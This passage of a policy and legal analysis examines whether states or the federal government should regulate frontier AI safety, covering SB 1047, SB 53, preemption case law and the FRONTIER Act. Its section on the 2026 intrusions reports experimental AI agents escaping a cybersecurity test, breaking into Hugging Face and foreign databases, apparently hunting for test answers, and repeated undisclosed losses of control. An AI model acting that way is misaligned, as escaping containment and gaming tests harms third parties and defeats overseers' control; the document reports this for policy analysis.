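Federal agencies may know more about which groups are trying to make biological weapons, but much of the relevant biology is in published research, and many of the people who understand it work at universities and companies. Wiener's defense of the bill to Lofgren, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, cited Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who expected AI models to be able to create novel pathogens soon.

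| Task | What it requires | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Check a model's answers about nuclear weapon design | Classified information | Federal government |
| Discover a foreign government's plan to steal a model | Intelligence agencies | Federal government |
| Control exports of chips or model weights | Power over foreign trade | Federal government |
| Negotiate testing rules with other countries | Diplomatic authority | Federal government |
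| Test a model for help with biological weapons | Scientific skill; classified information may help | Either level, or private testers |
| Require a written safety plan | Authority over the company | Either level |
| Require incident reports | Authority over the company and a secure way to receive reports | Either level |
| Protect whistleblowers | Employment law | Either level |

Most of what SB 53 requires is in the last three rows. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill did not prescribe particular standards for companies' disclosures. An official can check whether a company has published a safety framework without knowing any virology, but judging whether the framework is good takes more skill. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, concluded that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

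SB 1047 would have required more expertise because it would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. If the attorney general had sued to stop a release because a model could help design a nuclear device, the best evidence might have been classified, and the federal government could have refused to let a state court see it. California would therefore have depended on federal help to enforce this ban.

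### Competition for specialists

There is some evidence that California is competing for specialists. Hirst and Hossain, in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, report that the state's attorney general planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". A contributor to the Carnegie report has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, but two others went to Anthropic and OpenAI. These are only a few people, but they illustrate a problem OpenAI left out of its letter, which is that government agencies also compete with AI companies, and the companies usually pay much more. Stopping states from regulating would not change that.

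The argument becomes stronger as more states build their own testing teams. If all fifty states hired ten specialists each, they would need 500 people, many of them repeating the same work. States could avoid most of this duplication by using federal test results. SB 1047 would have relied on federal work to some extent by requiring developers to consider federal guidance.

### Diplomacy, exports and China

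OpenAI listed three international efforts that the Biden administration had joined: the Bletchley Declaration, the G7's Hiroshima Process and the Seoul Declaration. None was a treaty with binding rules for AI companies. Wiener told Lofgren that his bill's duties matched commitments the largest developers had already made in Seoul and to the White House. A state law that holds American companies to commitments the federal government encouraged is unlikely to create difficulties for American diplomats.

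State law could still complicate international negotiations. If the federal government wanted to offer Japan a deal in which each country accepted the other's safety tests, it could not promise that California would accept Japan's tests unless Congress or a binding agreement overrode the state's rule.

OpenAI's example of open models is also fair. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that the United States might share AI technology with allies and developing countries. If federal officials had wanted an American lab to publish a model's weights for that purpose, and California had considered the release unreasonably dangerous, SB 1047 could have stopped it. This was a real foreign policy drawback of SB 1047's release ban, which SB 53 does not include.

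The argument about China conflates the burden of safety rules with the added burden of rules that differ between states. Suppose American labs are six months ahead and safety tests delay each new model by two months. The tests would cut the lead by a third whether Congress or California required them. Only the extra delay from inconsistent state rules is a reason for federal control, and the three existing state laws are very similar.

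Some safety duties would also help the United States keep its lead. SB 1047 would have required developers to protect covered models from theft, including by "advanced persistent threats", a term usually applied to hackers working for governments. If such hackers copied a model's weights, the United States would quickly lose the lead that model gave it.

### The replies from Newsom and Wiener

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 five weeks after OpenAI's letter, but he rejected the claim that California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications. He said state agencies were already analyzing how AI might threaten California's critical infrastructure, under an order he had issued in September 2023. The state has reason to do this because local hospitals, police and emergency services respond first if an attack shuts down a power grid or starts an epidemic, even when the attacker is a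 foreign government.

Wiener answered OpenAI with endorsements from two former defense officials. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, had led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Andrew Weber had been assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs. Shanahan said the bill "picks up where the White House Executive Order on AI left off", according to Payment Expert's *CA Senator defends ‘highly reasonable’ SB 1047 AI bill against OpenAI concerns* (2024). He also said it laid the groundwork for discussion among federal, state and local governments.

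Two retired officials who knew the federal agencies OpenAI wanted to rely on did not think those agencies' work ruled out a state law, though they cannot speak for the national security establishment. Wiener overstated the case when he said that testing for catastrophic harm "can only strengthen our national security", because a test can delay a model that the military needs, and a carelessly published result can help an attacker.

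Wiener had also invited the argument about federal responsibility by telling Lofgren that SB 1047 addressed "severe and very tangible risks to national security". He quoted the former national security adviser Susan Rice, who objected to technology companies deciding the country's fate without constraint. Her remark supports government regulation of AI companies but does not show that a state should do it.

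### What the Constitution reserves to the federal government

Under the Constitution, Congress declares war, raises armies and regulates foreign commerce, while the president commands the armed forces and negotiates treaties. States may not make treaties, but they can legislate on some matters that affect national security. California, like the federal government, criminalizes possessing or using weapons of mass destruction.

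Under the doctrine of foreign affairs preemption, courts strike down state laws that intrude on foreign affairs. The Supreme Court applied it most broadly in *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968). Oregon let people abroad inherit property from its residents only if their country gave Americans similar rights and would let the heirs keep what they received. The case involved the estate of an Oregon resident whose relatives lived in East Germany. To apply the law, state judges had to decide how communist governments treated private property in practice, and some had used such cases to criticize those governments. The Court held that Oregon had intruded on foreign affairs, even though the Justice Department had said the law did not unduly interfere with its conduct of foreign relations.

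In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously held that federal sanctions on Burma preempted a Massachusetts law restricting state purchases from companies doing business there. Congress had passed the sanctions three months after the state acted and let the president adjust them as conditions in Burma changed. The Massachusetts law was stricter and left the president less to bargain with.

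*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) concerned a California law that required insurers doing business in the state to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. The law was meant to help Holocaust victims and their heirs recover unpaid claims. But the president had made agreements with Germany and other countries that relied on a voluntary process for settling such claims. The Court struck down the law 5–4 because forcing insurers to disclose their policies conflicted with the president's cooperative approach.

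### Where a safety law could come close

The laws in these cases targeted foreign governments, trade with a foreign country or wrongs committed abroad. SB 1047 would have required developers to take precautions with their own models to prevent deaths and damage, which states have traditionally done under their police power. A judge could have applied it without forming an opinion of any foreign government. Its reference to advanced persistent threats would have required a court to consider only how well a lab guarded against skilled hackers.

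*Garamendi* is the most useful of the three for an opponent of state AI laws because, like them, it involved compulsory disclosure in a field where the president preferred voluntary cooperation. The Biden and Trump administrations have both relied on voluntary arrangements with AI companies, whereas *Garamendi* rested on agreements with other countries. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court described its cases on such agreements as covering "a narrow set of circumstances", namely the settlement of claims against foreign governments or citizens.

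State and federal policy could conflict more directly if the president agreed with China to exchange the results of dangerous-capability tests and keep them secret, while California required developers to publish them. SB 53 reduces this risk by letting developers redact public documents to protect national security. It also excludes the federal government's lawful activities from its definition of catastrophic risk, so it gives the state no say over how the military uses a model.

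California would have a much weaker legal case if it banned models from a particular country, or set penalties based on how that country treated dissidents. The Ninth Circuit is likely to be strict about such laws. In *Movsesian v. Victoria Versicherung AG* (2012), it struck down a California law that gave victims of the Armenian genocide and their heirs more time to sue insurers. No treaty or federal statute conflicted with the law, but the court thought California was taking a position on foreign policy.

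### Nuclear power

States have kept more authority over nuclear power than people often assume, even though it is a dangerous technology with military uses and supporters of exclusive federal control can cite it as an example.

In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court considered a California law that blocked new nuclear reactors until a state agency found that the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. The state argued that without permanent disposal, plants might run out of storage and have to shut down, at great cost to customers. The Court accepted this economic reason and upheld the law. The law would have failed if California had adopted it to protect people from radiation, because federal law occupies the field of nuclear safety.

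Virginia went further by banning uranium mining. A company that wanted to mine a large deposit there argued that the state's real concern was radiation from processing the ore, a subject that federal law controls. In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), the Supreme Court upheld the ban by six votes to three. Three justices in the majority refused to investigate Virginia's motives, because Congress had left mining on private land to the states.

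States can also apply some of their general laws inside nuclear plants. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that federal safety rules did not bar punitive damages under state law after plutonium contaminated Karen Silkwood, a worker at a fuel plant in Oklahoma. In 1990 it let a laboratory technician sue General Electric under North Carolina law after she reported safety violations at a nuclear fuel plant and lost her job.

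If Congress treated frontier AI like nuclear power, a federal agency would decide whether a model was safe to release, and SB 1047's release ban would be void. States could still decide where to allow data centers, and they could still let injured people sue developers. They could probably also keep some protections for whistleblowers.

States lost their authority over nuclear safety because Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act and created a federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors, not merely because the technology was dangerous. Congress has created no such agency for AI, so the comparison with nuclear power supports passing a federal law but gives little reason to restrict states before one exists.

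### Chemical plants

Chemical security is a better comparison for AI as the law stands. Terrorists could steal dangerous chemicals or blow up a plant near a city, and both state and federal governments have regulated that risk. In 2005, New Jersey began requiring chemical plants to assess their security. A year later, Congress authorized the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a program run by the Department of Homeland Security. Plants had to report large stocks of any of about 300 chemicals, and the plants the department judged most at risk had to adopt security plans.

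In December 2007, Congress amended the federal law to let states keep or adopt stricter rules unless they actually conflicted with federal ones. The federal program restricted access to information about plants' weak points but let state officials with a need to know see it. A similar arrangement could let California read sensitive test results without publishing them.

The federal program lapsed on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked a quick vote in the Senate. Two years later, Congress had still not restored it. New Jersey's rules survived because they did not depend on the program, but many other states had no equivalent security requirements. The lapse also ended federal checks of plant workers against the terrorist watchlist, and no state could replace those checks.

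Chemical plants stay in one place, so New Jersey can protect its residents from a local plant in a way that California cannot protect its own from a model trained in Texas. The comparison still undermines the claim that a security risk must have a single regulator. It also shows that Congress can let a federal program lapse even when almost everyone in one chamber supports it.

### The AI intrusions of 2026

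In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. The models were running as agents, software that carries out tasks with little human direction. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. The agents gained access to five customer datasets. Hugging Face's investigation indicated that they were looking for answers to the test.

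The attack supports OpenAI's 2024 claim that frontier AI can create security problems too large for one state. The agents could have attacked a computer anywhere. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. California cannot conduct the diplomacy that follows such an attack, and its laws may not reach a lab in another state that makes the same mistake.

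The federal arrangements in place that summer were not designed to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. President Trump's June order provided for voluntary access to a model shortly before its developer shared it with outside partners, but the agents responsible for the attack were running on experimental models inside OpenAI. A developer could have followed the voluntary procedure and still lost control of a model during an earlier test.

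California's SB 53 also did not cover the attack, which the state said fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack apparently caused neither. SB 1047 would have been more likely to cover the attack, because its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed that the risk had increased, but the bill's reporting duty did not depend on anyone being injured.

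A month after the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 so that developers would monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and improve cybersecurity throughout development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes the company's strategy of "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible protections that later become a national standard. Nathan Calvin, who had followed OpenAI's lobbying on the law, replied that this seemed to him more or less like normal federalism.

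OpenAI still preferred federal rules, and Lehane, its global affairs chief, still wanted a national law with mandatory safety standards. But the company no longer thought California should stay out of regulating the security of frontier models. It may also have had commercial reasons for this change. Darren Kimura, a chief executive quoted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), suggested that smaller competitors might struggle to pay for the safeguards OpenAI wanted the law to require.

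### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in state court in San Francisco, alleging that it tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. He sued under two state laws that were not written for AI: the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares.

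An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that California's suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. At least eight other states were already suing the company over harm from its chatbots.

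The suit is good evidence that a state can investigate a frontier developer without classified information or a specialized agency. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta also says the company obstructed him by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen communications (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). A state or federal law requiring detailed reports of loss-of-control incidents would have given investigators more information at the start.

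The penalties are hard to predict because they depend on how a court counts violations. California is seeking up to $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The maximum would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, but $5 billion if it counted a million misled customers instead. California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of customers deceived, but the state would first have to prove the deception.

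A court order changing how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the money. OpenAI develops its models in San Francisco, so the order could protect people far outside California. But it would not bind OpenAI's competitors, and a contested case can take years. The Commerce Department took days to force two Anthropic models offline in June, though its legal authority was doubtful. Congress could give a federal agency clear authority to act that quickly against any developer in the country, and still let California sue a company that misleads its customers about safety.

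## How federal law can displace state AI law

SB 1047 had two clauses that deferred to federal law. Section 22609 made the bill inapplicable wherever federal law preempted it, which the Supremacy Clause would have done anyway. At most, the section required courts to remove only the preempted part. For example, if Congress had set its own rule on audits, California's audit requirement would no longer have applied, but the bill's whistleblower protections would have remained in force.

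Section 22603(j), on federal contracts, limited the bill's reach more than the Constitution clearly requires. A federal contract is not a statute and does not automatically override state law. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that a helicopter maker could avoid state-law liability for a design the military had approved, but only if the company had followed precise specifications and warned of dangers it knew about.

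The California Legislature offered developers a simpler exemption, which applied wherever a duty under SB 1047 would "strictly conflict" with the terms of a federal contract. If the Pentagon had ordered a version of a model that its developer could not shut down, the developer could have delivered it. But the developer would have had to meet all of the bill's requirements when it sold the same model to the public. The exemption did not cover the bill's rules on whistleblowers or computing clusters.

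SB 1047 would also have left other state law in place. A person injured by a model could still have sued its developer for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care.

No federal statute preempted SB 1047 in 2024. None expressly barred state rules on frontier AI safety, and no federal agency regulated the subject thoroughly enough to occupy the field. The bill also did not conflict with federal law, because a developer could have complied with it and still sent the Commerce Department the reports that President Biden's executive order required.

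Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 was the federal law that came closest to being an obstacle to SB 1047. It overrides state laws that would hold a website liable for what other people post, but SB 1047 regulated a developer's own testing and security, and a model's answers are not simply other people's posts.

### The choices in a preemption statute

A Congress that wants to displace state AI law has to make at least four choices.

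- **Floor or ceiling.** The federal minimum wage is a floor, so California can require employers to pay more. The federal law on medical devices is a ceiling, because it bars state requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones.
- **Subject.** Congress could displace rules on how companies develop models, rules on how people use them, or both. A rule on releasing a model is hard to classify because release comes between development and use.
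- **Replacement.** Congress can put a federal duty in place of the state one, or nothing.
- **Duration.** The displacement can be permanent or expire on a set date. Preemption does not repeal a state law, so a state could normally enforce it again after the federal ban expired.

The wording also determines whether injured people can sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in a patient's artery during a heart procedure. The Supreme Court held that the ban on additional state requirements for medical devices blocked his negligence claim, because a jury verdict can require a safer design just as a regulation can. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a musician who had lost her arm after a drug injection sue the manufacturer, although federal officials had approved the drug's label. Congress had not expressly barred such suits over drugs, and the Court treated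 the federal labeling rules as a minimum standard.

The table applies these choices to SB 1047 (had it become law), SB 53 and a negligence suit against a developer.

| Federal statute | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Negligence suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor with federal disclosure duties | Survives | Survives where it is at least as protective | Survives |
| Ceiling on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Loses those duties, but may keep its safeguards and release ban | Loses nearly everything except whistleblower protection | Survives if the statute exempts general laws |
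| Ceiling on rules for developing models | Loses most duties; the release ban is open to argument | Loses most duties | Survives if the statute covers only laws aimed at AI |
| Ban on all state AI regulation, with no federal duties | Unenforceable | Unenforceable | Depends on the exemption for general laws |

### The moratorium of 2025

The House passed the broadest proposal to block state AI laws on 22 May 2025, by 215 votes to 214, as part of a tax and spending bill. The proposal would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. General laws could have survived if they treated AI like comparable technology, which would have protected many negligence suits. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, the proposal would have stopped California from enforcing it until 2035.

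Senators were using a procedure that lets a budget bill pass by a simple majority but excludes provisions with no real effect on the budget. They therefore made the ban a condition of receiving new federal broadband money. Two Republicans, Ted Cruz of Texas and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, agreed to shorten it to five years, but Blackburn abandoned the deal, and on 1 July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. That autumn, Republican leaders considered adding similar language to the annual defense bill, which passed in December without it. Congress had not enacted any moratorium by early December 2026.

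### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

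The order could not void a state law by itself. The Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, and does not list presidential orders. A president can displace state law under a power granted by Congress or the Constitution, but no statute gives the president a general power to cancel state AI laws. The Supreme Court applied this limit in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had told state courts to reconsider the cases of certain Mexican prisoners to comply with an international court's ruling. Texas refused because its own rules barred a second review, and the Court held that the president could not override those rules alone.

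Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), also wrote, days after Trump signed the order, that the president had no authority "to 'eliminate' state laws". The administration's conduct fits his view. On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which it would not have needed if the order had been enough to displace state laws.

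A lawsuit can overturn a state law only if a judge finds that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. The order directed the Justice Department's lawyers to bring such lawsuits but gave them no new legal grounds.

Grant conditions can pressure a state to change its law, but they do not invalidate it. In 1987 the Supreme Court allowed Congress to withhold 5% of highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. In 2012 it ruled that Congress could not threaten states with the loss of all their Medicaid money, because the threat left them no real choice. Congress had written both conditions. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit held that President Trump could not withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officials, because Congress had not authorized him to. California could make a similar argument if it lost broadband money over SB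 53. The order's condition applies only to the money left after a state has paid for its networks, so a state could also keep its AI law and give up that money.

On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement. Under the statement, federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's act on algorithmic discrimination wherever the two conflicted. Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed the act by then. EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law.

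A policy statement explains how an agency reads the law, and courts do not have to agree. The Federal Communications Commission had already lost a similar argument over state net neutrality laws. On 29 November 2026, Broadband Breakfast still described the Federal Trade Commission's statement as a proposal.

### Lawsuits against state AI laws

As of early December 2026, neither the Justice Department nor any company appears to have challenged California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act in court. Broadband Breakfast's review of a year of federal attempts to displace state AI law mentions no such suit. A company would gain little from suing, because the RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027 and SB 53 requires little that the largest developers were not already doing.

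Other state AI laws have drawn challenges:

- **Colorado's act on algorithmic discrimination.** After xAI sued in April 2026 and the Justice Department moved to join it, Colorado replaced the act on 14 May with a milder law based on notices to consumers. No court had ruled on the challenge.
- **Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification".** The ban covers technology that makes fake nude images of real people. xAI sued, and in August 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement supporting the company, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Such a statement gives the court the government's opinion without making the government a party.
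- **California's AB 2013.** This law requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law took its trade secrets and forced it to speak. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued.
- **California's law on election deepfakes.** In August 2025 a federal judge ruled that section 230 preempted a law requiring large online platforms to remove or label deceptive election content.

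The deepfake ruling is the clearest example of an existing federal statute displacing a state AI law. It offers little help in a challenge to SB 53, which regulates what developers do and disclose about their own models. The Colorado case shows that a lawsuit can contribute to a law's repeal without a judgment, though the state was already debating changes to its act when the suit was filed.

A free speech challenge to SB 53 might be stronger than one based on the Commerce Clause. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and policed hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The court thought the law probably forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. California would answer that SB 53 requires facts about safety practices, such as how a company protects its model weights, and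 that courts give states much more room to compel disclosure of plain facts about a product. A developer would have a stronger objection to describing which risks it considers acceptable, since that is partly a matter of opinion.

In November 2026 the Justice Department formed another AI task force. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that it will coordinate the department's own criminal and civil cases involving AI. The department already had a separate task force for suing states.

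### The Obernolte–Trahan draft and the FRONTIER Act

The draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published on 4 June 2026 would have replaced state duties with federal ones. It would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not from regulating their use or deployment.

According to Roll Call, a document from Trahan's office said the bill would preempt AB 2013 and part of a California law on labeling AI-generated content. The document also said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", a word with no separate legal meaning in the bill. In practice, the states would have lost their own rules, and their attorneys general could have enforced the federal ones.

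Industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that a leading House Democrat had undercut it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because it preempted state laws too broadly.

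Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption clause before introducing the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Section 9 of the published text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of information about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports. States could still protect minors, regulate people and businesses that use AI, set rules for their own governments' use of it, and apply general laws that do not target AI developers. A negligence suit against a developer would therefore normally survive, as would suits like the one eight states filed against OpenAI on 14 October. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), that suit rests on state laws against unfair and deceptive business practices.

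Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act covers fewer state laws than the June draft did, but it has no expiry date, so a state could not enforce its displaced rules again until Congress changed the law. The draft would have let states do so after three years.

The word "new" is also unclear. It could mean obligations that a state adopts after the act passes, in which case SB 53 would survive. It could also mean obligations beyond the federal ones, in which case a state could keep a duty identical to a federal one. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the three existing frontier laws, which counts against the first reading. But judges give the words of a statute more weight than its sponsors' summary. Congress could settle the question by naming the laws it wants to displace.

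Section 9 would displace most of SB 53, which relies on disclosure, but it does not mention the heavier duties in SB 1047, such as safeguards against theft, shutdown capabilities and bans on releasing dangerous models. California could respond by passing some of these duties, which Newsom vetoed. A developer would argue that a state release ban interfered with the act's own process for stopping dangerous models. A court might agree, although the clause that makes this process exclusive applies only to federal officials.

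The federal duties would in some ways be stronger than the state ones. The Commerce secretary could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. Breaking the act's disclosure rules could cost a developer $1 million per day for each violation, while SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation.

The two laws also draw the line between large and small developers differently. SB 53's heavier duties start at $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The FRONTIER Act's start at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending on AI development, both measured over three years. The federal test would cover a well-funded start-up with few sales, which SB 53's heavier duties do not. But a frontier developer that earns $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI development in three years would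 no longer have to publish a safety framework under California's law, and the federal law would not require one either.

The act would directly limit one kind of negligence suit. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organization to judge whether their precautions were adequate. If the organization carelessly approved a model that then caused a catastrophe, the victims could still sue the developer, but they could not sue the organization under state law. They could sue the organization only in federal court over deaths or serious injuries, and they would have to prove willful misconduct.

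Public Knowledge, a consumer group, backed the FRONTIER Act in August, according to Capitol Releases. The bill has moved slowly since. On 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills that had passed a House committee that summer had reached a full House vote. On 19 November, Trahan published a new outline that would make the federal standard a floor instead of a ceiling, so stricter state laws would stand. At the start of December, the House had not voted on either version.

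### The Senate draft and Anthropic's bill

Senators Cruz, John Thune (the Republican majority leader) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) have been negotiating another bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court.

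These terms resemble SB 1047's two central duties, to take reasonable care and not to release a dangerous model, with the federal government in California's place. The bill would also override state AI laws, but how many depends on wording the senators had not published by 14 September. The Senate had not passed such a bill by early December.

Anthropic wrote its own proposal and circulated it privately in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web reported that month, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that under the proposal the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. A company's draft has no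 legal standing until a member of Congress introduces it, but Anthropic had been one of the states' more useful allies in the industry because it supported SB 53.

### The case for a ceiling

The best argument for a federal ceiling, which would bar stricter state laws, is that a floor would still leave developers with different rules in different states. If Congress required every developer to publish a safety framework but let states ask for more, Illinois would keep its annual audit, another state could add a different one, and developers would have to comply with both as well as the federal law. A ceiling would also address the complaint that California's legislators govern people who cannot vote for them.

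Supporters of a federal ceiling disagree about what the federal rules should require. The White House wants as few burdens as possible. OpenAI has asked Congress to adopt the approach of the three state laws and then override them. The Senate draft would go further than any of those laws by letting the government block a model. A company could reasonably support one of these ceilings and oppose the others.

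A federal ceiling on state AI rules does not necessarily reduce protection. If Congress enacted the FRONTIER Act's provisions for emergency orders, Californians would gain a safeguard that SB 53 does not give them, even though they would lose SB 53's disclosure rules. Wiener was open to a similar trade in 2024.

### The case for a floor

A federal floor lets states make up for a federal law that turns out to be weak or out of date. California's legislature can amend SB 53 next year to cover incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, but under a ceiling only Congress or a federal agency could close such a gap. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected on these grounds that the June draft turned the states' floor into a "federal ceiling".

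The FRONTIER Act partly addresses his concern. An official in the Commerce Department would review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year and could tighten them. But according to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the same official could only raise the thresholds for coverage, not lower them. Newsom warned in his veto message that smaller models could prove dangerous. If one did, the department could not extend the act to it, and states could not require its developer to disclose the risk.

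Other groups oppose any preemption. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) objected to leaving oversight largely to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections. Supporting a federal law does not necessarily mean supporting a limit on stricter state laws. On 24 September, 26 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to set up a comprehensive framework immediately, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026).

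Under a federal floor, it can be difficult to decide which state laws are stricter. Suppose federal law requires a detailed incident report within ten days, while a state requires a short one within 72 hours. The state's rule provides earlier warning, but the federal rule provides more information. If a court had to choose the more protective rule, developers might not know for years which one applied. Congress could avoid much of this uncertainty by requiring courts to compare each duty separately, so that a state could shorten the deadline without weakening the federal rule on content.

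Congress could also use a ceiling for some duties and a floor for others. A ceiling makes most sense for rules on how developers train their base models, because those rules affect customers everywhere. A floor would cause far fewer problems for rules on whistleblowers or incident reports. Most of SB 53 would survive under that division, but SB 1047's release ban would survive only if California limited it to models offered in the state.

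In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the November elections to leave differing state laws in place but thinks they could lead to a federal standard. Democratic control of Congress improves the chances of a federal floor, which would let states set stricter rules. But a federal law will still need Republican votes, and many Republicans want a ceiling, which would prevent states from setting stricter rules.
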